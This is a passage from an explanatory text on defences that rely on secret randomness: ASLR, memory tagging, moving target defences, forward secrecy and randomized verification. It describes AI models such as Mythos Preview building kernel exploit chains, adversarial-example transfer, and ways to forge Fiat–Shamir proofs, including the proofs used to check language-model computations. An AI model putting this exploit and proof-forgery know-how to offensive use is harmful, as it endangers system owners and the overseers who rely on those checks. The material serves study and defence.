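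Such leaks often come from a flaw that makes a program read past the end of a buffer and send back the data there. Verichains' *Two bytes to RCE* describes a 2026 case in nginx, one of the most widely used web servers. A single programming mistake produced two flaws, one that let a visitor read current memory addresses and another that let the visitor overwrite memory. Together they let the visitor take control of the official build of nginx 1.30.0 without guessing any addresses.

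An attacker who can't read memory directly may still be able to test guesses at a secret one piece at a time. Bittau and colleagues did this with Blind ROP. Many programs put a *canary*, a secret random value, between the buffer and the return address. The program checks the canary before it uses the return address, so an overflow that overwrites both normally stops the program. But an attacker can make the overflow just long enough to replace only the canary's first byte. The server then answers as usual if the new byte equals the old one, and crashes if it doesn't.

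A byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker finds the right one in 128 tries on average and moves on to the next byte. An eight-byte canary takes about a thousand tries instead of 2^63. The attacker then guesses the return address the same way, which reveals where the program's code is. On 64-bit Linux, Bittau and colleagues needed 640 requests on average to defeat ASLR this way, compared with 2^27 (134 million) for guessing the whole offset. At the speed of the 2004 attack, this takes about four seconds instead of ten days.

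They then took over servers whose program files they had never seen, using crashes to locate useful fragments of code. The attack took under 4,000 requests and under 20 minutes. It worked against nginx, MySQL with a flawed encryption library, and a small server that a colleague had written for the test. It depends on the server restarting with the same memory layout, so it fails if the server randomizes the addresses of all its code and chooses a new layout after each crash.

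Some leaks don't cause crashes. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early, a technique called *speculative execution*. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, including any error that a bad address would have caused. The discarded work can still leave traces, for example in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read faster than main memory. An attacker can learn what the discarded instructions did by measuring access times.

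The PACMAN attack used speculative execution against *pointer authentication*, in which the processor computes a short code from a pointer and a secret key and stores it in the pointer's unused bits. The code has at most 16 bits, but a wrong guess normally crashes the program. PACMAN tested its guesses speculatively, so wrong ones caused no crashes for a monitor to detect. Iravani and colleagues report that it found a valid code on Apple's M1 chip in about 2.94 minutes, and that speculative probing can also reveal ASLR offsets.

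### Is kernel randomization a hard barrier?

The *kernel*, the core of an operating system, often has its own version of ASLR, called KASLR. In April 2026 Anthropic published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that can find software flaws and write exploits for them, often without human help after the first instruction. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced a working exploit 181 times on one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, where an earlier Anthropic model had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

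On Linux, the model wrote nearly a dozen exploits that give an ordinary user account full control of the machine, each combining two to four flaws. A flaw that lets an attacker write to kernel memory is of little use alone, because KASLR hides the kernel's memory layout. The model therefore looked for a second flaw that let it read kernel memory and work out where to write. In one chain, it used the first flaw to defeat KASLR, the second to read an important data structure, and the third to change memory that the kernel had already released. The model also found a way to bypass KASLR without an illicit read, because the kernel was deliberately giving one of its own pointers to ordinary programs.

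The model found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over the network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them.

It did break into FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, over the network and without a password, through a 17-year-old overflow in the file-sharing server. FreeBSD doesn't randomize the position of its kernel, so the model could work out the addresses it needed from the public code. It still had to forge a secret identifier, because the server rejects requests without a valid one. Forging one requires the machine's ID and start time, which have about 2^32 possible combinations. The model found that the server discloses its ID and approximate start time to anyone who asks, which left only a few guesses.

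Carlini and colleagues conclude that AI will weaken defences that only make attacks tedious, since a model can complete tedious steps quickly. They contrast this "friction" with "hard barriers", naming KASLR and W^X as examples of hard barriers.

The label fits W^X because there is nothing to guess or leak. Whether it fits KASLR depends on what the attacker can read. Someone who has a write flaw, can't read any kernel memory, and crashes the machine with each wrong guess faces a real barrier, and extra computing time won't do much to overcome it. But an attacker with a suitable read flaw can find the random offset with a subtraction, so KASLR in effect only forces attackers to find one more flaw. Programs running on the machine have many ways to look for one, and AI has made the search cheap. A thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, a system known for its security, cost less than $20,000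 and turned up several dozen findings. KASLR therefore looks more like friction against local attackers than the report suggests.

The failed remote attacks are better evidence for the report's claim, since a remote attacker usually has fewer ways to read memory. But Carlini and colleagues credit Linux's layered defences as a whole and don't say how much KASLR contributed. The comparison with FreeBSD doesn't isolate KASLR's effect either, because the vulnerable function there also had no canary. FreeBSD's compiler settings add canaries only to functions with text buffers, and the programmer had declared this buffer as a list of integers.

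The results also describe one model at one time. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May that they had been most worried by the model's ability both to turn flaws into building blocks and to combine those into complete attacks. The second ability is relevant to KASLR, which forces an attacker to combine a read with a write.

### Four-bit tags

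*Memory tagging* adds a second, even smaller secret. The chip designer Arm proposed its version, the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), in 2018. It gives each block of memory a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, and every valid pointer to the block carries the same tag in its unused bits. Whenever the program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags. In synchronous mode, a mismatch stops the program immediately.

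This catches both kinds of flaw described at the start of this section. GitHub's *Gaining kernel code execution on an MTE-enabled Pixel 8* (2024) explains that an overflow runs into a neighboring block with a different tag, while a use-after-free fails because the system has retagged the block since the old pointer was made. To get past the check, an attacker has to supply a pointer with the right tag or be lucky enough that the tags match by chance.

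A blind guess at a tag has a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of being right. If an attack needs three correct tags in a row, its chance falls to 1 in 4,096, about 0.024%, as Jamf's *MTE as a microscope* calculates. If it needs only one, an attacker who can try again with fresh tags after every crash has a better than even chance within eleven tries. Five tries give a 28% chance, compared with 1 in 13,000 against PaX. The tag is useful mainly because wrong guesses cause conspicuous crashes. Repeated restarts could, for example, alert a journalist that someone is trying to plant spyware on their phone.

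Part of the protection doesn't depend on secrecy. If the system always gives neighboring blocks different tags, a plain overflow into the next block always fails, even if the attacker knows all the tags, because the overflow uses the program's own pointer and can't change that pointer's tag. Google Project Zero (2023), a team of security researchers, suggested doing this by alternating between odd and even tags. However, an attacker who can forge a pointer and knows whether the target's tag is odd or even then has only 8 values to choose from instead of 16, which doubles the chance of guessing correctly.

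The defence against forged pointers depends on keeping tag values secret (Brand, 2023). Attackers who can read pointers from memory also learn their tags. The processor also has to compare tags during speculative execution, where a mismatch doesn't cause a crash, so attackers might be able to test guesses silently, as PACMAN did with pointer authentication. Google Project Zero looked for such a side channel in 2023 and found none.

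In 2024 researchers from Seoul National University, Samsung and Georgia Tech found a side channel that leaks memory tags. Their attack, TikTag, used speculative execution on Google's Pixel 8 phone to learn the tag of a chosen address, and succeeded more than 95% of the time in under four seconds. If an attack has three steps that each require a tag, leaking the tags at a 95% success rate raises the chance of completing all three from 0.024% by guessing to about 86%. The 2023 tests were competent, but they could rule out only the channels the team thought to try.

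Attackers can also bypass the tags. GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* describes a flaw in the driver for Arm's Mali graphics chips that let an ordinary program take control of the kernel even with memory tagging switched on. The flaw gave the program access to memory that the kernel had already released. The processor doesn't compare tags for this kind of access, so longer tags wouldn't have stopped the attack.

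Apple considered the original MTE too weak to defend against attackers and worked with Arm on an enhanced version. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes the resulting system, which shipped with the iPhone 17 in September 2025 and later with M5 Macs. The system always checks tags synchronously, because a delayed check gives an attacker time to act. It also checks access to untagged memory, which the original design didn't do. Much of the protection comes from software that places different types of data in separate areas of memory, and tags protect the small blocks within each area.

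Much of the design serves to keep the tags secret:

- The processor's speculative execution doesn't depend on tag values, so its timing shouldn't reveal them. This is aimed at attacks like TikTag.
- The system frequently reseeds the pseudorandom generator that chooses tags, so that an attacker can't predict the next ones from those already seen.
- A separate protected component guards the stored tags, even if an attacker has compromised the kernel.
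- A further measure limits how much memory an attacker can read through Spectre variant 1, a well-known speculative leak. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code to make exploitation more than 95% reliable.

Apple's own attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that had worked against earlier iPhones and couldn't restore any of them, even after swapping in new flaws. This is good evidence that the system makes attacks harder, but it doesn't prove a limit that holds for every attack. Apple itself says that perfect security doesn't exist.

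The first public bypass of Memory Integrity Enforcement came about eight months after its launch. The security firm Calif found two flaws in macOS on 25 April 2026 with the help of Mythos Preview. By 1 May it had an exploit that gave an ordinary account full control of an M5 Mac with the defence active in the kernel. The model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, while human experts did much of the work of getting past the new defence.

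*Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) described the flaws in July, after Apple had fixed them. One lets a malicious file server get the Mac to send it leftover kernel memory. The other makes the kernel treat one type of data as another, so that it uses a number chosen by the attacker as a pointer. The exploit again combines a read flaw with a write flaw. The paper doesn't make clear whether the exploit learned the tags, guessed them or avoided the check, so it doesn't show that Apple's measures to keep the tags secret failed.

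Blazakis and colleagues invited others to build their own exploit from the same two flaws. Suiche (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, gave the task to an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. After five days the agent could write to kernel memory but hadn't gained full control. The kernel blocked two direct routes by keeping user privileges in read-only memory and signing important pointers. KASLR was the main obstacle to the other routes. The agent had worked out the kernel's offset on nine boots but couldn't do so reliably, and it was still restarting the machine to try to find a usable address in the leaked memory.

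The agent, which wrote the post itself, blames the test setup. It was attacking a virtual machine with little going on in memory, and it says a busy physical Mac would have leaked more. That is plausible, and it suggests that the same two flaws can be enough to defeat KASLR on one machine but not on another, depending on what the leak contains.

### Defences that need no secret

*Memory-safe languages* such as Rust and Swift also check every memory access, but against rules that don't depend on a random value. If a program tries to read the 101st byte of a 100-byte buffer, the check blocks it, even if an attacker knows every address in the machine. Rust's compiler also prevents most use-after-free errors before the program runs by tracking which part of the program owns each block of memory and rejecting code that could use a block after its release.

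These guarantees have exceptions because Rust lets programmers handle raw pointers in sections marked *unsafe*, and code that accesses hardware directly must do this. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such section of a *virtual machine monitor*, the software that separates customers who share a computer in the cloud. According to Carlini and colleagues, the flaw let a customer write outside the permitted memory and into the host's, but the model didn't manage to turn it into a working exploit. The larger problem is the existing C and C++ code, which Iravani and colleagues think nobody can easily rewrite.

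CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, brings similar checks to C and C++ programs. It replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*, which hold an address, the limits of the memory it may reach, and the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. A program can narrow these limits but can't widen them. A hidden bit marks each valid capability, and the processor clears the bit if the program overwrites the capability with ordinary data. Software can't set that bit, so an attacker who knows a capability's exact contents still can't forge one.

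Both CHERI and memory tagging attach extra information to pointers, but only tagging relies on the attacker not knowing it. An attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing a 4-bit tag, and doesn't need to guess if the tag leaks. CHERI stops every out-of-bounds write, as long as the processor works correctly and the software sets the bounds properly. It needs a separate mechanism to prevent use-after-free, because a capability (a CHERI pointer) to freed memory stays valid until the system finds and revokes it.

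CHERI also requires new processors and recompiled software, and it makes pointers bigger. Iravani and colleagues list 256 bits per pointer for the original design, compared with 64 bits for an ordinary pointer, and later versions compress this to 128 bits. ASLR needs no extra memory and runs on existing processors, which helps explain why it is nearly universal while CHERI remains rare.

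## Changing the secret before it can be used

A leaked memory address is useful to an attacker only while the program's memory layout stays the same. ASLR usually randomises the layout once, when the program starts, and a server may then run for months. A *moving target defence* re-randomises a secret while the system is running, so that what the attacker has learned goes out of date. The secret can be a memory layout, a network configuration, an encryption key or the weights of a machine-learning model.

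Redrawing the secret hardly slows an attacker who guesses blindly, but it can stop one who has found a leak if the secret changes before the attacker can use what leaked.

### Guessing at a moving secret

Suppose a layout has n bits of entropy, so there are 2^n equally likely offsets. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can try the offsets in order without repeating any. The right one is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so the expected number of guesses is

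(1 + 2 + … + 2^n) / 2^n = (2^n + 1)/2.

If the defender draws a new layout after every guess, a wrong guess rules nothing out. Each guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^n, so the attacker needs 2^n guesses on average, slightly less than twice as many as against a fixed layout. Adding one bit of entropy to a fixed layout would also double the number. Shacham and colleagues, whose attack on 16-bit ASLR took 216 seconds on average, concluded that redrawing the layout adds at most one bit of security against brute force, however often the defender does it.

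An attacker who tries all 65,536 values of a fixed 16-bit offset is certain to find it. If the offset changes randomly after each guess, the chance that 65,536 guesses all fail is (1 − 1/65,536)^65,536, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds about 63% of the time.

| Guesses | Success, fixed layout | Success, new layout each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.008% | 0.008% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |
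| 131,072 | 100% | 86% |

A server that shuts down after five crashes therefore gains practically nothing against guessing by redrawing as well.

In 2004, Shacham and colleagues thought that rerandomizing a running C program wasn't feasible. They noted, however, that rerandomizing frequently could limit the damage if the memory layout leaked.

### A race against the clock

Suppose the defender changes the secret every T seconds, and an attacker needs s seconds to turn a leak into a successful attack. If the leak happens at a random moment, the time left until the next change is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The attacker needs at least s seconds of it, so the leak is usable with probability

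max(0, 1 − s/T).

With s = 2, the attacker has an 80% chance of success if the secret changes every 10 seconds, a 50% chance if it changes every 4 seconds, and no chance if it changes every second.

If T is 2.5 seconds, a single leak works only 20% of the time, but an attacker who can trigger ten leaks unnoticed has an 89% chance that at least one works. An attacker who can tell when the secret changes can start right afterward. The defender therefore needs T to be smaller than s, and s depends on the attacker's tools, which tend to get faster.

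This race matters in *just-in-time code reuse* attacks. Some defences shuffle the functions and instructions inside a library, so that one leaked address no longer reveals where everything else is. *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (Snow, Monrose and colleagues, 2013) showed that an attacker who can trigger a read flaw repeatedly can map the shuffled code during the attack. The attacker starts from one known code address and reads the page of memory around it. Call and jump instructions on that page lead to other pages, which the attacker reads in turn until there are enough code fragments to build an attack program on the spot. Snow and colleagues did this from a script running in Internet Explorer, and they argue that even ideal shuffling fails if it happens only once.

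In *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (2020), Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues measured how long such a search takes in programs including nginx and Firefox. To stop it, the defender would have to change the layout at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the program. Collecting enough fragments to carry out any computation took 2.2 to 5.8 seconds, depending on which address leaked first. These times are for one search method, so a faster method could require more frequent changes.

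### TASR and Shuffler

*Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (Bigelow, Hobson and colleagues, 2015) describes TASR, a system that does not require an estimate of s. To exploit a leak over a network, an attacker must first receive output from the program and then send it new input. TASR moves the program's code between these two events. The kernel sets a flag whenever the program produces output. When the program next tries to read input, the kernel moves the code to a new random address if the flag is set, and only then hands over the input. Any code address in the attacker's message is then out of date, so the attacker has to guess the new one.

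When TASR moves a running program's code, it has to update every stored code address. If it misses one, the program will probably crash, and if it changes an ordinary number as if it were an address, it corrupts the program's data. Bigelow and colleagues therefore modified a compiler to record where the code addresses are. TASR doesn't move data, because C programs often treat data addresses as ordinary numbers and the compiler can't reliably tell the two apart.

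In a test on nginx, TASR stopped Blind ROP, which finds an address byte by byte, in the first of its six stages, because a correctly guessed byte was useless by the next request. TASR doesn't stop attackers whose own code runs inside the target program, such as a script in a browser, because they can read an address and use it without any output in between. It therefore doesn't stop just-in-time code reuse as Snow and colleagues demonstrated it. An attacker can also overwrite only the last part of an address to reach nearby code without knowing where the whole block is.

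TASR slowed a set of standard benchmark programs by 2.1% on average and 10.1% at most. These programs compute heavily but communicate very little. The one that slowed most changed its layout only twice, and another slowed by 5.5% without changing it at all, so the figures mostly measure the time spent keeping track of addresses. A busy web server, which has to change its layout at nearly every request, could slow down much more, and Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't capture this.

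*Shuffler* (Williams-King, Gobieski and colleagues, 2016) randomly rearranges a program's code at regular intervals, typically every 20 to 50 milliseconds. It replaces stored function addresses with numbers that refer to entries in a hidden table, so when it moves a function, it only has to change the table entry. A background thread prepares the next copy of the code while the program runs the current one, so at a 20-millisecond interval the program pauses for only about 0.06 milliseconds per change. Changing the layout every 50 milliseconds slowed benchmark programs by 14.9%.

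Williams-King and colleagues report that published just-in-time attacks took between 2.3 and 378 seconds. With s = 2.3 and T = 0.05, even the fastest of these attacks has no chance of winning the race unless it becomes 46 times faster. Unlike TASR, Shuffler doesn't depend on the attacker being at the other end of a network connection, but it does depend on further secrets, the hidden table and a key that encrypts return addresses. It also can't pause the program if a new layout isn't ready in time, so 50 milliseconds is a target, not a guaranteed limit.

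### When moving the target helps

Four years before TASR, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, argued that these defences often help much less than people expect. They sorted attacks by strategy:

| Strategy | What the attacker does | Benefit of redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a flaw that doesn't involve the secret | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply the secret to the attacker's data | None |
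| Brute force, entropy reduction | Guesses, or builds an attack that works for many values of the secret | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Leaks the secret with one request and uses it in the next | Possible, if redraws are very frequent |
| Incremental | Learns the secret piece by piece | Possibly large |

In one example of an incremental attack, a program scrambles its own instructions with a four-byte key, so that code injected by an attacker turns into nonsense. The attacker can test one byte of the key at a time and needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes. If the defender changes the key every 100 probes, the attacker has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding all four bytes before the key changes. If the defender changes it every four probes, the attacker has to guess every byte correctly on the first try, which is as hard as guessing the whole key at once.

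At 150 probes a second, the speed of the 2004 attack on Apache, an attacker needs three or four seconds on average to find a fixed key. The attack takes about 12 minutes if the key changes every 100 probes, and more than three years if it changes every four. Evans and colleagues call changing the key every 100 probes ineffective. It improves on a fixed key by far more than a factor of two, but 12 minutes is still not much protection.

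Evans and colleagues also thought that redrawing the secret fast enough to stop probing attacks would slow most services too much. TASR and Shuffler partly overcome this problem, at least on benchmarks. Evans and colleagues considered redrawing after suspicious events such as crashes, but warned that an attacker might find a probe that doesn't set off the trigger. TASR's trigger is hard to avoid over a network, because leaked information has to leave the program.

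Their point about circumvention has held up better. In *Address-Oblivious Code Reuse*, Rudd, Skowyra and colleagues (2017) built two exploits against nginx and one against Apache that work without the attacker learning where any code is. They attacked defences that hide each code address behind a stand-in. By comparing the target's memory with that of their own copy of the program, they worked out which function each stand-in referred to, then copied the ones they wanted to places where the program would use them. They did not test defences that change the layout while the program runs, but a similar attack might work against Shuffler, because it also replaces function addresses with stand-ins, numbers that stay the same when the code moves.

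In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell modeled these defences mathematically and found that some settings even make the protected system less secure. For example, suppose a server has ten possible configurations and an attacker knows how to break one of them. If the administrator picks one at random and keeps it, the server has a 90% chance of being safe. If the administrator rotates through all ten, the attacker can wait for the vulnerable one.

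Evans and colleagues also discuss a design that needs no secret. The server runs two copies of a program, one that uses only addresses beginning with 0 and one that uses only addresses beginning with 1, and sends every input to both. An address supplied by an attacker can be valid in at most one copy, so the copies behave differently and a monitor raises an alarm. This works even if the attacker knows both layouts. The design doesn't stop attacks that need no absolute address, and the server has to do everything twice. The copies must also behave identically on normal input, which is hard to ensure in programs that run several threads.

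### Old keys still open old messages

Changing an encryption key regularly, or *key rotation*, looks like the same defence, but it protects less. A program's old addresses are useless once it has moved, whereas an old key still decrypts recorded messages. If Alice and Bob change keys every week, a leaked key exposes only one week of messages, but an attacker who recorded those messages can read them no matter how long after the change the key leaks.

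*Forward secrecy* means that a key stolen today can't be used to decrypt yesterday's messages. Alice and Bob can get it with a simple method: they hash each day's key to compute the next day's, then erase the old one. A thief who copies Friday's key can compute Saturday's, but can't reverse the hash to find Thursday's. To keep later keys secret from the thief, Alice and Bob have to mix in new randomness that the thief doesn't see.

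Web browsers usually get forward secrecy from temporary keys. Alice draws a secret number a and sends g^a, while Bob draws b and sends g^b, using the same kind of arithmetic as ElGamal encryption. Both can then compute g^(ab), from which they derive the key for this conversation. Bob's long-term key only signs his message to prove that it came from him. Afterward they erase a, b and the shared key. Someone who steals Bob's long-term key a year later can impersonate him but can't read the old conversation. An older method encrypted the conversation key directly to the server's long-term RSA key, so anyone who stole that key could decrypt every recorded session.

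Forward secrecy depends on erasing the old secrets, since a copy left in a backup would undo the protection. It also fails if someone finds an efficient way to compute a from g^a.

### Replacing a machine-learning model

A defender can also try to protect a classifier by replacing it with a newly trained one. Training involves many random choices, so a different seed gives different weights. An *adversarial example*, an input that an attacker has altered slightly to fool one model, might then fail to fool its replacement.

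*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a single step of this defence. The attacker had a published model, while the defender secretly used one retrained from a different seed. Attacks built on one model worked less well against the other but remained effective. Attackers can also train more models and look for an input that fools several of them at once. With enough models, this succeeded almost as often as attacking the hidden model directly.

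An attacker who draws a thousand random memory offsets learns nothing about the one on the server. But models trained on the same data with the same code tend to make similar mistakes, so an attacker who has the data and code can train other models and practice on them. Even a 128-bit seed, which is impossible to guess, doesn't prevent this. Suppose an altered input fools 60% of the models that the training code could produce. If the defender switches to an independently trained model every hour, an attacker who sends that input once an hour has about a 99% chance of succeeding within five tries.

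Models of different designs may have less in common. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested attacks built for each of eight classifiers against the other seven. The transfer rate was never zero, but for one pair it was only 0.6%. Switching between two such models should protect better than changing the seed, at least against an attacker who has prepared for only one of them. An attacker who knows both designs can search for an input that fools both, and a low transfer rate doesn't show that such inputs are rare.

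Developers usually make a model more robust through *adversarial training*, which means training it on adversarial examples. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on models trained this way transfer to other models significantly better than attacks built on ordinary models. An attacker can therefore use the same method to build better practice models.

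## Random challenges issued after a commitment

A moving target defence has to change its secret before the attacker can use what leaked. A defender who draws the random value only after the attacker has committed to a move has no such deadline and can make the value public. Many methods for checking someone else's computation work this way.

Suppose Alice pays a cloud company to multiply two square tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, each with n rows, and the company sends back a matrix C. Redoing the work by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a trillion if n is 10,000. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check. Alice draws a column r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. She multiplies a matrix by a column three times, using n² multiplications each time, so one round takes 300 million for the same n.

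A correct C always passes, because A(Br) = (AB)r. If C is wrong, let D = AB − C. Some entry d of D, in row i and column j, isn't zero. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, and the entry in row i is

d·r_j + (a sum that depends only on the other bits of r).

Whatever the other bits are, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes this number by d, so it can't be zero for both values. At least one of the two equally likely values of r_j therefore exposes the error, so a wrong C passes a round with probability at most 1/2. It passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Twenty rounds still take about 170 times fewer multiplications than redoing the computation.

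This bound holds even if the company has unlimited computing power and knows Alice's program, but the company must not know r when it chooses C. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The correct product has the rows (1, 3) and (3, 7). If the company knows that Alice will use r = (1, 1), it can send a matrix C with the rows (2, 2) and (3, 7). Multiplying by (1, 1) adds up each row, and both matrices have row sums of 4 and 10, so the wrong answer always passes. With a random r it passes half the time, because it passes for (0, 0) and (1, 1) but fails for (1, 0) and (0, 1).

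Extra rounds don't help if Alice publishes all her columns beforehand. If there are 20 known columns and n is larger than 20, some nonzero row gives zero when multiplied by each of them, so the company can add that row to any row of C and still pass every test. To rule out every wrong answer in advance, Alice would need n independent columns, and testing those by the textbook method is at least as much work as the original multiplication. She can safely publish r once she has received C.

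### Interactive proofs

Freivalds's check is a simple case of an *interactive proof*, in which a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* of a claim by exchanging messages. The prover may lie and may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier is honest but can do only limited computation. In the lecture notes by Sudan and Sastry (2003), the verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 if the prover is honest. *Soundness* requires that no prover can get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the proof enough times and taking a majority vote makes both error probabilities arbitrarily small.

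The verifier can use public coins, as Bob did in the telephone toss, or *private* coins, where the prover sees only questions computed from them. Some proofs fail if the coins are not private. The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming, but showing that no such renaming exists is harder, because graphs with 20 points have more than 10^18 possible renamings.

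In the private-coin proof, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, renames its points at random and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the renamed graph gives no information about the coin, so the prover is right only half the time and has about a one in a million chance of answering 20 questions correctly.

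A prover who sees the coin can answer every question correctly even when the graphs are isomorphic, so the verifier has to keep the coin hidden until the prover has answered. In Freivalds's check, it is enough to toss the coin after the prover has made the claim, but here the prover still has to answer a question about the coin.

### Replacing private coins with public ones

In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that every claim with a private-coin proof also has a public-coin proof. They did this by turning the claim into a statement about the size of a set.

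Renaming the points of the two graphs in every possible way produces a set of graphs. Assume for simplicity that each graph has n points and no symmetry, so that it has n! different renamed versions. If the graphs are isomorphic, both produce the same versions and the set has n! members. Otherwise it has 2·n! members. To prove that the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover therefore only has to show that the set is large. Using sequences of seven graphs from the set widens the gap, because there are 2^7 = 128 times as many sequences when the graphs are not isomorphic.

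The verifier tests the set's size with a public random hash function and a public random target, and the prover has to find a member of the set that hashes to the target. In the version Sudan and Sastry give, a large set has more than 2^m members, a small one has fewer than 2^m/100, and there are 2^(m−4) possible targets. Each member hashes to only one target, so a small set can hit at most 16% of them, whatever the hash function. A large set has more than 16 members per target on average and hits at least two thirds of the targets. The prover must also show that the member belongs to the set, here by giving the renamings.

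The prover can safely see the target before answering because the two graphs determine the set. If no member of the set hits the target, the prover has no valid answer to give. Naor's commitment scheme can publish its random string in advance for the same reason. For other private-coin proofs, Goldwasser and Sipser applied the size test to the coin sequences that would lead the verifier to accept, since there are many of these if the claim is true and few if it is false.

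According to Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, converting an interactive proof to use public coins adds only a constant number of rounds but can make the honest prover's running time grow faster than any polynomial. The soundness error also becomes much larger, so the original proof must have a very small error.

Arnon and Rothblum proved that no general conversion can avoid the slowdown if it uses the original prover and verifier only as black boxes. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography needs them. The slowdown can be avoided in some cases, such as proofs in which the verifier tosses very few coins. Private coins can therefore make an honest prover's work feasible, though they don't let a verifier check more kinds of claims.

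### Computing the challenge with a hash function

A public-coin verifier only tosses coins until the final check, so a program could generate its challenges. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed letting the prover compute the challenge by hashing the commitment. The prover then computes the reply and publishes it with the commitment and challenge. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the proof without a live verifier.

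The transform is useful when many people need to check the same proof. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, explains that voters can prove their ballots are well-formed without waiting for anyone to send a challenge. Systems that prove what an AI model computed also use the transform, because a live exchange is usually impractical, as *zkComposer* (2026) notes. It would not work for the private-coin graph proof, because the prover would compute the coin that must stay hidden from it.

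The hash must cover everything the prover could otherwise change. In Freivalds's check, the company could compute r by hashing A, B and C. If it hashed only A and B, it would know r before choosing C and could cheat as it did with (1, 1). Cryptographers call a transform with this gap *weak Fiat–Shamir*. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes proofs for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. To avoid the gap, its prototype hashes the request, the commitment to the model's weights and all earlier messages before it computes each challenge.

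Even when the hash is complete, a cheating company can retry in private. Twenty rounds give an error probability of about one in a million, which is good enough if Alice tosses the coins herself, because the company gets one attempt and she sees it fail. If the company computes r by hashing, it can alter the wrong entry of C slightly and hash again until the result passes. This takes about a million tries, which a laptop can finish in seconds for small matrices. In general, q tries raise a success probability of ε to at most qε, just as with guessing a key. Alice should therefore require something like 128 rounds, so that the company would need about 2^128 tries.

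In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) measured an attack on their own system for checking language models, which commits to intermediate results throughout a computation and then proves randomly chosen pieces of it. When the commitment alone determined which pieces were chosen, a cheater could falsify a result and recommit until the sample missed it. Each try took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop with the small model GPT-2.

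Retrying is a problem even with a perfect hash function. The usual security proofs for Fiat–Shamir assume that the hash function is perfect, meaning that it acts as a *random oracle* and returns a truly random output for every new input. A real hash function is a short public program that other programs can run. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this fact in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) to attack proofs based on GKR, a widely used public-coin protocol for checking long computations. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) explains that, for every choice of hash function, they could construct a computation for which the verifier accepts a false result.

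The attack works because the computation being proved includes the hash function, so it can compute the proof's challenge in advance and prepare values that pass. The three researchers also showed how to rewrite any program so that it behaves exactly as before, but the verifier will accept a proof of whatever output the attacker chooses.

The attack needs a program built for the purpose and big enough to compute the hash, so a cheat can't use it to forge proofs about an ordinary program that the verifier has chosen. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to break real systems, because the setting is highly contrived. Matthew Green, in his blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), is more worried about what the result implies about ideal models, which can create confidence in schemes that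 are completely insecure in practice.

Both reactions seem reasonable, but verifiers have a particular reason to be cautious with AI providers. A provider often converts its own model into the program to be proved, so it may be able to hide something in that program. The verifier should control the conversion or at least inspect the result. The 2026 work on GKR soundness is cautious in another way. It proves soundness only for the version with truly random challenges, not for Fiat–Shamir. A computer has checked the core of the proof.

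### Public randomness beacons

A *randomness beacon* publishes fresh random values on a fixed schedule. NIST's beacon releases 512 bits every minute. If a prover commits to a result at noon and must use the 12:05 value as the challenge, retrying in private is useless, and outsiders can check the proof later.

A random challenge issued after a commitment works only if the prover gets one commitment and can't choose the round. Lim and Yong warn that someone who registers many commitments before the beacon's release can then present whichever one happens to pass the challenge. They want a trusted service to record exactly one commitment per request, and they don't want a retry to give the prover another chance to pass.

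The beacon's operator is another possible weak point. NIST signs each value and links it to earlier ones by hashing, so it can't rewrite old values without being detected. However, the operator knows each new value before anyone else and could share it early or choose one that favors a particular party.

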